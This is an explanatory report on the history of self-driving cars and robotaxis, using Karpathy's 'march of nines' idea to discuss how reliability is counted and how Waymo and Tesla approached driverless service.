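# The self-driving car "march of nines" as a precedent for AI automation

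## Self-driving cars from first demonstrations to driverless taxis

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a person. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. Companies now run thousands of robotaxis, mostly in American and Chinese cities, and many have nobody in the driver's seat. Reaching this point took much longer than many people in the field expected.

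In about 2014, some three years before he took charge of self-driving at Tesla, Andrej Karpathy rode in one of Google's experimental cars. It drove him around Palo Alto, California, without a mistake. He thought the finished product was very close, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, "and then it still took a long time". Google's project, which later became the company Waymo, needed roughly another decade to offer driverless rides on a large scale. Karpathy calls the work of those years a "march of nines". He expects the same for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to carry out multi-step tasks. How well driving serves as a precedent depends on what the 2014 car still lacked and how much of the delay was due to the technology.

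### Demonstrations from 1986 to 2015

Karpathy dislikes the phrase "took a decade", partly because the demonstrations go back much further than his ride. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began research on computer-controlled vehicles in 1984, with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its first vehicle, a van called Navlab 1, followed in 1986. In 1995 a successor, Navlab 5, steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego while researchers on board controlled the accelerator and brake. The remaining 2% was about fifty miles. The trip was mostly on highways, which have few of the pedestrians, cyclists and junctions found in cities.

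DARPA later offered a prize of $1 million, in March 2004, to any team whose vehicle could cross 150 miles of the Mojave Desert by itself. No vehicle finished, and the best, again from Carnegie Mellon, drove a little over seven miles. The following year five vehicles completed a desert course, and Stanford University's modified Volkswagen, named Stanley, won $2 million.

The third race, in November 2007, added traffic. Dmitri Dolgov, now Waymo's co-chief executive, was on the Stanford team and described the race in *Dmitri Dolgov*, an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. DARPA laid out a mock town on a closed air base, gave each team a crude map and a list of places to reach, and sent the empty cars out among one another and professional human drivers, but no pedestrians. Carnegie Mellon won, and Stanford came second after losing time to a bug. Stanford's software did not start planning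 for the next waypoint until the car had reached the current one. At one oval near the finish, this left too little room to change lanes for the exit, so the car drove an extra lap each time it came round. The same rule caused no such trouble where the road left more room. This was typical of the faults that occupied the industry afterwards, in which a car drives well until a particular combination of road and task exposes an assumption nobody had noticed.

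Google's founders had followed the race, and in 2009 about a dozen engineers, including Dolgov, started a self-driving project at the company. Their two goals were to drive 100,000 miles under software control, far more than anyone had done, and to complete each of ten difficult 100-mile routes without human intervention. One route crossed all the bridges of the San Francisco Bay Area, another followed the mountain roads around Lake Tahoe, and others ran through downtown Palo Alto and San Francisco. The team met both goals in 2010, after roughly a year and a half.

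That was a remarkable result for 2010, but it is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. Suppose a car needs help at random moments, once every hundred miles on average. It will still complete a given hundred-mile route without help a bit more than a third of the time, so a team that can keep trying will collect ten clean runs before long. A taxi that needs help that often would still need someone at the wheel. A single ride around Palo Alto, like Karpathy's, is even weaker evidence. Looking back on the ten routes, Dolgov compared the milestone to reaching a peak and finding that it was only the start of the climb. He made the same distinction, saying that doing something once with a prototype, to learn about the problem, is very different from engineering a product whose failure rate you measure and reduce.

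For the next couple of years the Google team worked on driver assistance for freeways, in which the software steers and brakes but a human stays responsible and must watch the road. Around 2013 the team dropped this and committed itself to cars with no driver, having concluded that the two are fundamentally different things to build. One reason is that a driverless car has no human to catch the software's mistakes, so the software has to cope with every failure, including its own.

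In 2015, Steve Mahan, a blind man and an old friend of the project, rode on public roads in Austin, Texas, in a small rounded prototype with no driver, steering wheel or pedals. There was no police escort or chase car. Dolgov calls it the first fully driverless trip on public roads anywhere, but says the team made the trip only a few times, on one fixed route, after a tremendous amount of engineering and checking.

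### Forecasts that failed

Encouraged by progress like this, car and ride-hailing companies set dates for deploying self-driving cars. In August 2016 Mark Fields, then chief executive of Ford, promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In November 2017 General Motors, which had bought the San Francisco start-up Cruise, told investors to expect robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019.

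All three predictions were wrong. Ford gave up its plan in 2022. In 2021 human drivers were still giving almost all of Lyft's rides. General Motors came closest, since Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, three years late and only at night in part of the city. The need to impress investors probably explains some of the companies' optimism. But Karpathy made the same misjudgement after his ride in the Google car, when he had nothing to sell.

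### What the software has to do

Engineers usually divide the driving task into four jobs, which the software repeats many times a second.

The software's first job is perception, which turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of what is around the car: a cyclist ahead on the right, a parked van beyond her, a car coming up behind. Prediction estimates what each of them will do over the next few seconds. The cyclist, for example, will probably swing out to pass the van. Planning then picks a path and a speed, here slowing down to leave her room, and control converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Mistakes carry forward from one job to the next. If perception mistakes the cyclist for a signpost, the software will predict that she stays still, and even a perfect planner will then steer the car into her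 path.

The cars of 2007 already had this basic layout and much the same kinds of sensor. The methods have changed since then, as Waymo's Dolgov explained to an investor in *Building the World's Most Trusted Driver* (George and Dolgov, 2024). Around 2012, a type of neural network suited to images greatly improved perception. After 2017, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, similarly improved prediction and planning, because the movements of cars and people form sequences, somewhat like words in a sentence. More recently, developers have trained large models "end to end" to turn sensor readings directly into a path for the car.

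Dolgov thinks each of these advances made it easier to get started, but none was enough to finish. With a current end-to-end model and a good simulator, he said, a team can have a great demonstration almost out of the box, or a driver-assistance product. The hard problems are in "that remaining 0.0001%", a figure he used loosely. One example from the conversation is pulling over to drop off a passenger, which looks trivial on a map. In a dense city, the software has to account for whether the car will block another vehicle, whether a garage door beside it has begun to open, and where the passenger wants to get out.

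Dolgov has an interest in stressing this extra work, since his company's lead depends on having done it. But Karpathy, who worked for Tesla, a rival, and still prefers its strategy, gives much the same account. He describes a "demo-to-product gap" that is widest where failures do the most harm. A passenger on a demonstration ride sees the ordinary cases, which make up nearly all of driving. Whether the car can run without an employee inside depends on what engineers call the long tail, cases that are each so rare that the passenger will almost certainly encounter none of them.

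### Levels of automation and a few terms

Companies and regulators describe these systems using a six-level scale published by the engineering association SAE International. The levels are based on how the software and the person share the driving.

| Level | What the software does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
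| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road at all times and stays responsible |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives by itself within set limits, and brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot go on | Nothing, so the driver's seat can be empty |
| 5 | Drives anywhere that a human could | Nothing |

The levels describe how much a car relies on a person and where it can drive, though people often read them as a ranking of skill. A level 2 car may drive for an hour without a fault, but it is still level 2 because somebody has to watch in case it makes a mistake. A level 4 car needs nobody watching, but it may be confined to a few square miles. Driver assistance means levels 1 and 2, today's driverless robotaxis are level 4, and nobody has built a level 5 car. Karpathy will consider self-driving done when people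 no longer need to get a driver's licence. That is close to level 5, which is why he can ride in Waymo's cars "all the time" and still say that the job is nowhere near finished.

A level 4 car drives itself only within its operating domain, which engineers call the "operational design domain". This is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the company lets the system drive, with the regulator's consent where the law requires it. A company can make its problem easier by shrinking the domain, for instance to dry streets below 35 miles an hour, so two claims of "driverless service" can describe very different achievements.

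A safety driver is an employee who sits in the car during testing, watches the software and can take over. In driverless operation, which Waymo calls "rider-only", no employee is in the car. Robotaxi companies still provide remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere advise the car when its software cannot handle a situation or, in some systems, drive it. Karpathy suspects that there is more remote assistance than passengers realise. He told Patel that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight, but added that he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system.

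### The companies and their position in late 2026

Five companies matter most in this history. Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent Alphabet since December 2016, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. Tesla, the electric-car maker, sells driver assistance to the public and has run robotaxis since June 2025, after its chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted for years that they were about to arrive. Cruise carried passengers without drivers in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. Zoox, which Amazon bought in 2020, builds a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals and opened it to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. Apollo Go, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities by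 October 2026, including test sites, and had logged more than 390 million kilometres of automated driving, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Baidu's quarterly results.

Waymo's cars have driven over 200 million miles autonomously. Tesla claims 10 million for its robotaxis, but Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this figure may include supervised miles. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. On 11 November 2026, California barred it from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones, according to Popa (2026) in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every other market, and they now drive only on surface streets.

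## What a "nine" of reliability means and how it is counted

Engineers often describe a system's reliability by counting the nines in its success rate. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. Karpathy uses this scale to explain why self-driving took so long.

### Karpathy's argument

In October 2025 Patel asked Karpathy what happened in the years between the first good demos and cars that drove themselves. He answered by measuring the gap between demo and product in nines. A demo that works 90% of the time has only its first nine. The product needs a second, third, fourth and fifth, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". Most of that work is finding and fixing the situations, or "pockets of behavior", in which the system fails in the real world. This is why he says demos leave him "extremely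 unimpressed". He is a little more impressed by a demo he can try himself than by one prepared for him, but he doesn't think he can judge from either how many nines are left.

His evidence is his roughly five years at Tesla, from 2017 to 2022. He said the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in that time, but that he did not know the exact number. He didn't say what Tesla was counting or how he measured the work, so the claim that each nine takes equal work is an experienced engineer's impression. Companies' records of safety drivers taking over offer a rough check on it.

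Karpathy thinks the same argument applies to serious software, where one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He exempts "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write a casual program and barely check the result. If such a program fails, its author can run it again, so one or two nines may be enough.

Some of Karpathy's critics also disagree with him about how many nines are enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that Waymo already "works great" and that the economics will follow. Karpathy's standard for finished self-driving is a world without driver's licences, which probably requires several more nines than a good taxi service in a few cities.

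### Equal work, equal time or ever more of both

Karpathy said that each nine takes the same amount of work, but people who repeat his argument often change it. Superagent (2025), a software vendor's blog, says each new nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined, then quotes Karpathy's own version a few lines later. The newsletter Pure Signal AI Intelligence (2026) says, "Each nine is harder than the last." Nikhil Mungel, an engineer writing in VentureBeat, is closer to the original, writing that each nine takes "comparable engineering effort".

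The difference is large. The table below shows the total work needed to reach each nine if the first takes one unit.

| Nines reached | Each takes the same work | Each takes as much as all before it | Each takes ten times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 111 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 11,111 |
| 6 | 6 | 32 | 111,111 |

Suppose a team has reached three nines of reliability and needs six. By Karpathy's account, it has done half the work. By Superagent's, it has done an eighth. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the one before, the team has done about a thousandth of the work, and six nines is probably out of reach.

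Some of the retellings may confuse a tenfold improvement, which every nine is by definition, with a tenfold increase in effort. But people who build these cars also talk as though later nines take more work. When the chipmaker Nvidia announced driving software in January 2026, Musk replied that reaching 99% is easy but that dealing with the long tail is "super hard", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia's Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There*. Waymo's Dolgov may agree. According to Summify's machine-written summary of one of his talks, he called the cost of later nines exponential, though that word may not be his.

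Karpathy and Musk could be describing the same experience. Suppose a car fails on 100 of every 1,000 trips. Its second nine removes 90 of those failures, its third removes 9, and its fourth removes 0.9. If each nine takes a year of work, the team removes a tenth as many failures each year as it did the year before, and that will feel "super hard" even though the work per nine hasn't changed. Checking the result gets harder, because a team has to drive at least ten times as far to see failures that are ten times rarer. The two men would disagree only if Musk meant that each nine takes more engineering work than the last, and neither gives figures that would settle it.

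Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it takes the same amount of time only if the team works at a constant pace. Karpathy remembers two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. In *Tesla, TSLA & the Investment World*, a thread on a forum for Tesla owners, one poster assumed a nine every six months and calculated that Tesla would go from 99% to roughly the human average in a year and a half. At Karpathy's pace, those three nines would take five to seven and a half years. Another poster objected that each nine is ten times harder than the last, so no fixed interval makes sense.

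Karpathy's own view of coding agents changed within months. In October 2025 he told Patel that companies could not yet use agents as employees because "they just don't work". A few months later he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By March he was saying that he had hardly typed a line of code since December, Fortune (2026) reported. "Basically work" is not a measured success rate, and the AI companies may have put a lot of work into those weeks. Still, anyone who had based a timetable on his march of nines in October would have had to revise it by spring.

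### Per mile, per trip or per year

A success rate needs a unit. "99% reliable" could mean that a car gets through 99% of miles, trips or years without a failure, and these are very different levels of reliability.

The arithmetic is simple. If a car gets through one unit with probability *p*, and each unit is independent of the others, it gets through *n* units in a row with probability

*p*ⁿ

For distances it is often easier to start from the failure rate, in failures per mile. The chance of a clean run is then very nearly

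exp(−rate × distance)

Suppose a car fails once every 10,000 miles on average, so that *p* is 0.9999 for a single mile.

| Unit | Calculation | Chance of no failure | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mile | 0.9999 | 99.99% | 4 |
| A five-mile trip | 0.9999⁵ | 99.95% | 3.3 |
| A year of 10,000 miles | 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 37% | 0.2 |

Every row describes the same car. A company that wants to impress will quote its reliability per mile, while a passenger cares about its reliability per trip. A city that allows 1,000 of these cars should expect 1,000 failures a year, or nearly three a day. *Achieve full march of the 9s in 2026?*, a post on an investors' forum, counts by the mile and calls a car with one accident in 1,000 miles "99.9% safe". At normal mileage, that car would crash about ten times a year.

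Dolgov's "remaining 0.0001%" has the same problem, because its meaning depends on what is counted. One failure in a million miles would be a very good record. But driving software makes many decisions a second, and at ten a second, one failure in a million decisions would mean a failure about every 28 hours.

The choice of unit affects the number of nines a system has more than the number it gains over time. A unit ten times longer removes about one nine at both the start and the end of the period, so the gain stays much the same. "Two or three nines in five years" therefore means that failures became 100 to 1,000 times rarer, even if no unit is given. "It works 90% of the time" needs a unit, because the car needs help every ten miles if the figure refers to miles, but about every 95 miles if it refers to ten-mile trips.

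The formula also depends on failures being spread evenly, and often they aren't. If a thousand cars each drive 10,000 miles a year and together have 1,000 failures that occur at random, about 370 cars will have no failures that year. But if all the failures happen on a few awkward streets where only 100 of the cars ever drive, the other 900 will have none, even though the average failure rate is the same. The company could also immediately gain several nines by keeping its cars off those streets, without improving the software.

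Mungel applies the formula to AI agents as well: a ten-step job at 99% per step succeeds about 90% of the time.

### Human drivers on the same scale

*Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has the figures needed to place human drivers on this scale. It reports 6.18 million police-reported crashes that year over 3,294 billion miles of driving. About 1.68 million of the crashes injured somebody and 36,297 killed somebody. That is one police-reported crash for every 533,000 miles, one injury crash for every 2 million miles and one fatal crash for every 91 million miles. There were 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly more than the number of fatal crashes because some crashes kill more than one person.

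These rates count crashes, and many crashes involve two or more vehicles. To find how often a given vehicle is in a crash, we have to count vehicles instead. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, lists 10.9 million vehicles in the 6.18 million police-reported crashes. It estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes, including unreported ones, involving 23.3 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024* lists 309 million registered vehicles, so the average vehicle covers about 10,650 miles a year. The table combines these figures.

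| What counts as a failure | Miles per vehicle between failures | Nines per mile | Chance that an average vehicle avoids it for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, reported or not | 141,000 | 5.2 | 93% |
| Police-reported crash | 301,000 | 5.5 | 96.5% |
| Crash that injures somebody | 1.07 million | 6.0 | 99.0% |
| Crash that kills somebody | 59 million | 7.8 | 99.98% |

So human drivers have between five and eight nines per mile, depending on which kind of failure is counted. Patel suggested to Karpathy that a human makes a mistake "every 400,000 miles or every seven years". The two intervals don't match, because an average vehicle takes almost 38 years to cover 400,000 miles and covers about 75,000 in seven. Given the failure rates above, 400,000 miles is plausible for a fairly serious crash, while seven years would suit something milder, perhaps an unreported scrape.

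National averages are a rough guide to what a good driver can do, because they include trucks and motorcycles, country roads and freeways, and a lot of bad driving. Crashes with a drunk driver accounted for 30% of traffic deaths in 2024. A fair human benchmark for a robotaxi has to use data from the kind of roads it drives on.

The averages also improve, though slowly. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 3.35 in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024, and NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates that deaths fell another 2% in that period while people drove slightly more. Fifty years of seat belts, airbags, better roads and better hospitals have added about half a nine. Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, but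 it started from a far worse level, where there was much more to fix.

### Stalls, scrapes and deaths

Even the number of traffic deaths depends on the counting rule. NHTSA's total of 39,254 for 2024 includes people who died within 30 days of a crash, while the National Safety Council allows a year and counts 42,789. Less serious failures leave much more room for choice about what to count, and self-driving cars have some failures that crash statistics omit. For example, a car may stop in the road because its software can't determine how to proceed, and stay there until someone helps.

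Tesla's results call for the first quarter of 2026 included two such counts for its robotaxi service. Asked about safety, an executive said "we have zero incidents". Musk said the biggest problem was the car "being scared to move" or getting stuck, according to StationLM's *Tesla's Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. These statements can both be true, because the executive was counting only safety incidents, while Musk also treated a stuck car as a failure.

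A company can also trade one kind of failure for the other. If engineers make the software stop whenever it is unsure, the car will probably hit fewer things but block more streets, so it will gain nines if the company counts collisions and lose them if it counts stalls. Most stalls are only a nuisance, but a car that stalls in front of a fire engine can lead to a death even if it hits nobody.

For this reason, "five nines per mile" could describe an excellent car or a terrible one. A robotaxi that got stuck once every 100,000 miles would be a very good taxi, but one that killed somebody that often would be more than 800 times as deadly as the American average.

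## How Waymo removed the driver, city by city

Waymo makes its problem easier by starting with a small operating domain. It removes the driver once its cars can drive there on their own, and only then expands the domain. The opposite approach is to sell driver assistance that works almost everywhere and improve it until nobody has to watch. In August 2026 Waymo called this approach a "false summit", a remark that Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* treats as aimed at Tesla.

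Waymo's method kept the service tiny for years. In March 2022, nearly five years after its first trial riders, it was giving only hundreds of rides a week in Phoenix, according to Waymo (2022). But the method let its engineers learn early about problems that a safety driver hides. If a badly parked truck blocks the lane, for example, a safety driver steers round it in seconds, while a car with nobody at the wheel has to find its own way past or wait for help.

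### Sensors, maps and a boundary

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras detect the colours and lettering the software needs to read traffic lights and signs, but they measure distance poorly and work badly in the dark. Lidar measures distance precisely by day or night, but heavy rain and fog scatter its pulses. Radar works through rain and fog and measures speed directly, but its picture is coarse. In one case, the software detected a pedestrian hidden behind a bus from faint lidar reflections off the person's feet, under the bus. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that a mix of sensors is "indispensable".

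If each of the three sensors missed one pedestrian in a hundred, and the misses were independent, all three would miss the same pedestrian only once in a million, an improvement from two nines to six. The real gain is smaller because the misses are related. For example, a person standing behind a wall is hidden from all three sensors.

The cars also carry a detailed map of every street they serve, including lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. Wessling (2025) explains in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit* that the software locates the car by comparing what the sensors detect with the map. Satellite positioning alone can be off by several metres among tall buildings, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane. The map also makes perception easier because it records where each traffic light hangs, so the software only has to work out which colour is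 lit. But the map can go out of date overnight if a construction crew moves the lanes.

Each city has a service boundary, and riders can't book trips that cross it. In September 2026, the service area was 350 square miles in Phoenix and more than 330 in San Francisco, but only 50 to 60 in most of the newer cities, according to Bloomberg figures reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). San Francisco had over 1,200 cars, while Tampa had dozens. Waymo later expands these areas. In late October, it announced nearly 250 more square miles across five cities, to open within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

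### The order of steps in a new city

Waymo goes through the same steps in each city:

1. Employees drive the cars by hand and map the streets.
2. The software drives, with a safety driver at the wheel.
3. Waymo removes the safety driver, and only employees ride.
4. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list.
5. Anyone with the app can book a ride.

During the supervised tests, engineers compare the car's driving with a baseline from cities where the service already works. If the car does worse, they look for the local cause and adjust the software. Waymo says in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that these local differences are "becoming fewer with every city".

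The biggest decision is whether to move from the second step to the third, because after that nobody in the car can correct a mistake. Dolgov told George that no single statistic is enough to decide. Waymo looks at crash figures, and it also compares what its car did in particular dangerous moments with what a model of an always attentive, skilled human driver would have done. Dolgov admitted that it is a good question whether such a driver exists.

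The later steps let Waymo find remaining problems while few people are exposed to them. Employees will put up with an awkward drop-off and write a useful report about it, and a waiting list lets the company control how fast demand grows.

Waymo repeats much of this order whenever it widens the domain in another way. In Dallas, it planned driverless freeway tests as the last step before offering freeway rides. At Miami's airport, employees rode before the public did. When the Hyundai Ioniq 5 joined the test fleet in July 2026, Waymo put a specialist back in the car, although the same system was already driving other vehicles without one.

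### From Phoenix to 15 cities

Waymo began in the suburbs east of Phoenix, where the roads are wide and straight and it seldom rains. It took on trial riders in 2017 and launched a paid service in December 2018, with safety drivers still at the wheel. Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018) reports that the company's cars had driven 10 million miles on public roads in 25 cities by that October. This driving was supervised, and it took Waymo two more years to offer the public a driverless service in one city.

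That service opened in October 2020 and covered about 50 square miles of the same suburbs. San Francisco, with its hills, fog and crowded streets, was a much harder second city. Waymo removed the driver there in March 2022, at first only for employees, and let everyone ride in June 2024. Los Angeles followed in November 2024. Waymo opened in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta that June, both through Uber's app.

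Waymo did not offer riders freeway trips until November 2025, when it began them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Freeways don't have the pedestrians and junctions of city streets, but a car at 65 miles an hour needs a long distance to stop, and stopping in the lane when the software can't determine what to do is dangerous. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo later added Miami and Austin, then suspended driverless freeway rides in all five areas.

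Waymo opened to the public in ten new cities in 2026. It started in Miami in January. On 24 February it began carrying public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando (Korosec 2026, *Waymo robotaxis are now operating in 10 US cities*). Nashville followed in April, Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, and Las Vegas two weeks later.

That makes 15 cities. Published counts vary because sources use different criteria. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) gives 14 for 1 September, before the Las Vegas launch, and counts a city once members of the public can take driverless trips there, even if they need an invitation. *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (Herger, 2026) gives 16 metropolitan areas, apparently because it counts San Jose separately from San Francisco. CNN's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving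 cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 "operating areas" in November.

### How much faster each city became

The table shows how long Waymo took to get from its first driverless operation in a city to a service open to everyone.

| City | Driver removed | Open to everyone | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | November 2017 (a few cars) | October 2020 | 35 |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 |
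| San Antonio | late 2025 | October 2026 | about 10 |
| Dallas | late 2025 | August 2026 | about 8 |
| Nashville | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 to 5 |
| San Diego and Tampa | July 2026 | October 2026 | about 3 |

The newest service areas are about as big as the one that opened in Phoenix in 2020, so starting smaller doesn't explain the fall from three years to three months. Most of the fixes Waymo's engineers made in Phoenix and San Francisco seem to have worked elsewhere too. If every city had its own long tail of strange situations, each would have taken about as long as the last.

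Still, the table makes Waymo's improvement look greater than it was. It leaves out the work done before Waymo removes the driver. SanDiegoVille (2025), a local news site, reported that supervised tests in San Diego began in early 2025, which makes the full time there about 20 months. San Francisco's 27 months also include time spent waiting for California's permits, so the software doesn't account for the whole period.

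Waymo also chooses which cities to enter. When it announced its expansion to Las Vegas in *From the road* (2025), it described the driving there as "familiar" and similar to cities it already served. Most of its cities are warm, and Denver is the only one with regular heavy snow. In February 2026, Waymo expected to begin service in Washington and Detroit that year, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Neither had opened by mid-November. Waymo's other chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said then that going from mapping to paid rides can take months in some places but much longer where there are no rules for robotaxis. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo is starting work in Toronto in 2026 and hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028.

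### What changed in the software and the car

Waymo's software in 2026 has little in common with what Google's team used in 2009. Back then, engineers chose by hand which image features the software should look for. According to the podcast description of Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), Waymo now trains one large "foundation model" on driving data and uses it to power the driver, a simulator that generates traffic, and a "critic" that judges the driving.

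A model that size is too big for the computer in a car, so Waymo uses distillation, in which engineers train a small model to reproduce what the large one does. Dolgov said in the interview with George that this works much better than training a small model from scratch. Waymo was also combining its driving models with models trained on images and text, hoping the general knowledge in those models would help with things its cars had rarely or never encountered.

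Waymo does not rely on one large network alone to drive its cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even models with trillions of parameters "hallucinate", or make things up. He said a person can ask a chatbot for another answer, but a moving car has to act on the first one. Dolgov added that large models are weak at planning towards a goal and at reasoning about three-dimensional space, so Waymo builds other systems around them.

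Simulation has grown alongside the models. By August 2024 Waymo's cars had driven about 15 million miles without a driver and tens of billions in simulation, more than a thousand simulated miles for every driverless one. Replaying recorded drives isn't enough to test new software. Suppose the old version passed a cyclist and the new one slows down behind her. The recording doesn't show how the cyclist or the driver behind the car would have responded, so the simulator has to generate their behavior.

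Dolgov wants this simulated world to have realistic sensor readings, human behavior and event frequencies. The frequencies matter most for counting nines. If the simulator produces ten people running into the road for every one in real life, engineers can use them for training, but they must correct for the excess before calculating a failure rate. Also, when one foundation model powers both the driver and the simulated traffic, the same error about how people behave could appear in both, and the tests might miss it.

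Waymo has also changed the car. Most of the fleet has been Jaguar I-Pace electric cars, to which Waymo adds its fifth-generation sensors and computer. The sixth generation has a simpler set of sensors that costs much less. It first appeared on the Ojai, an electric van that the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr makes and Waymo fits out in Arizona. The Ojai began carrying public riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 28 May 2026, and by August about 300 were in commercial service, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026). The Las Vegas fleet is mainly Ojais.

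### Rides and cars

Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, about three quarters of all the rides it had given by the end of that year. Its announcements of weekly paid rides show a steep climb and then a long gap.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 5 times in 12 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 times in 11 months |
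| March 2026 | 500,000 | 2 times in 11 months |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" | No new figure in 8 months |

In February 2026, when Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week, Mawakana said it would pass one million a week by the end of the year. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting site, estimates that Waymo gave between 550,000 and 700,000 a week in November. It bases this partly on the cars' weekly mileage, which had risen by about half since the spring.

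Mileage is a poor guide to rides, though. In California, Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, according to state data examined in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles had no rider aboard. California's ride count gives a better estimate of the national total. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, with a little over half of its cars. If its cars elsewhere were equally busy, it gave a little over 600,000 rides a week nationally, or fewer if the newer cities were quieter. Either way, Waymo will almost certainly miss its target.

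Waymo is also behind schedule in expanding its fleet. In October it had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds that the company wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026. Recall filings in November covered 4,488 vehicles, only about 600 more than were in the fleet in June.

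More cars would not necessarily have meant more riders. Hubbard suggests several reasons for the empty miles, including a fleet that was growing faster than demand and cars preparing to serve new areas. The weak months, July and August, coincided with an earlier pause in freeway service, and rides rose 24% in September as freeway service was returning. A taxi limited to surface streets loses the most time on longer trips, so the size of Waymo's operating domain affects how many people want a ride as well as where they can go.

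## How Tesla moved from driver assistance towards driverless service

Tesla could start with a system that operates on nearly every road its customers use because a person stayed in charge. Waymo is still working towards that coverage. Tesla has sold driver assistance since October 2015, first as Autopilot, which was mainly for highways, and later as a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles city streets. The owner remains legally responsible. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) calls the product "FSD (Supervised)" and says in a footnote that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

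Tesla sells driving software that still needs human supervision and uses data from customers' cars to improve it. Once the software no longer needs supervision, Tesla plans to let cars already on the road become robotaxis. On an October 2025 earnings call transcribed by AlphaStreet, Musk said a software update would do this for millions of cars.

### Cameras, simple maps and one large network

Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. He argues that cameras and good software should be enough, because people drive by sight and roads are designed for human vision. Cameras are also cheap enough to put on every car Tesla sells. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, while Karpathy worked there. Karpathy has since defended the decision, arguing that engineers have to buy, calibrate and write software for every extra sensor, and that the software has to select which reading to use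 when two sensors conflict.

The disadvantage is that nothing else on the car can compensate when the cameras' view is poor. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. According to Tesla's update, the version released in April 2026 has sharper perception in low visibility.

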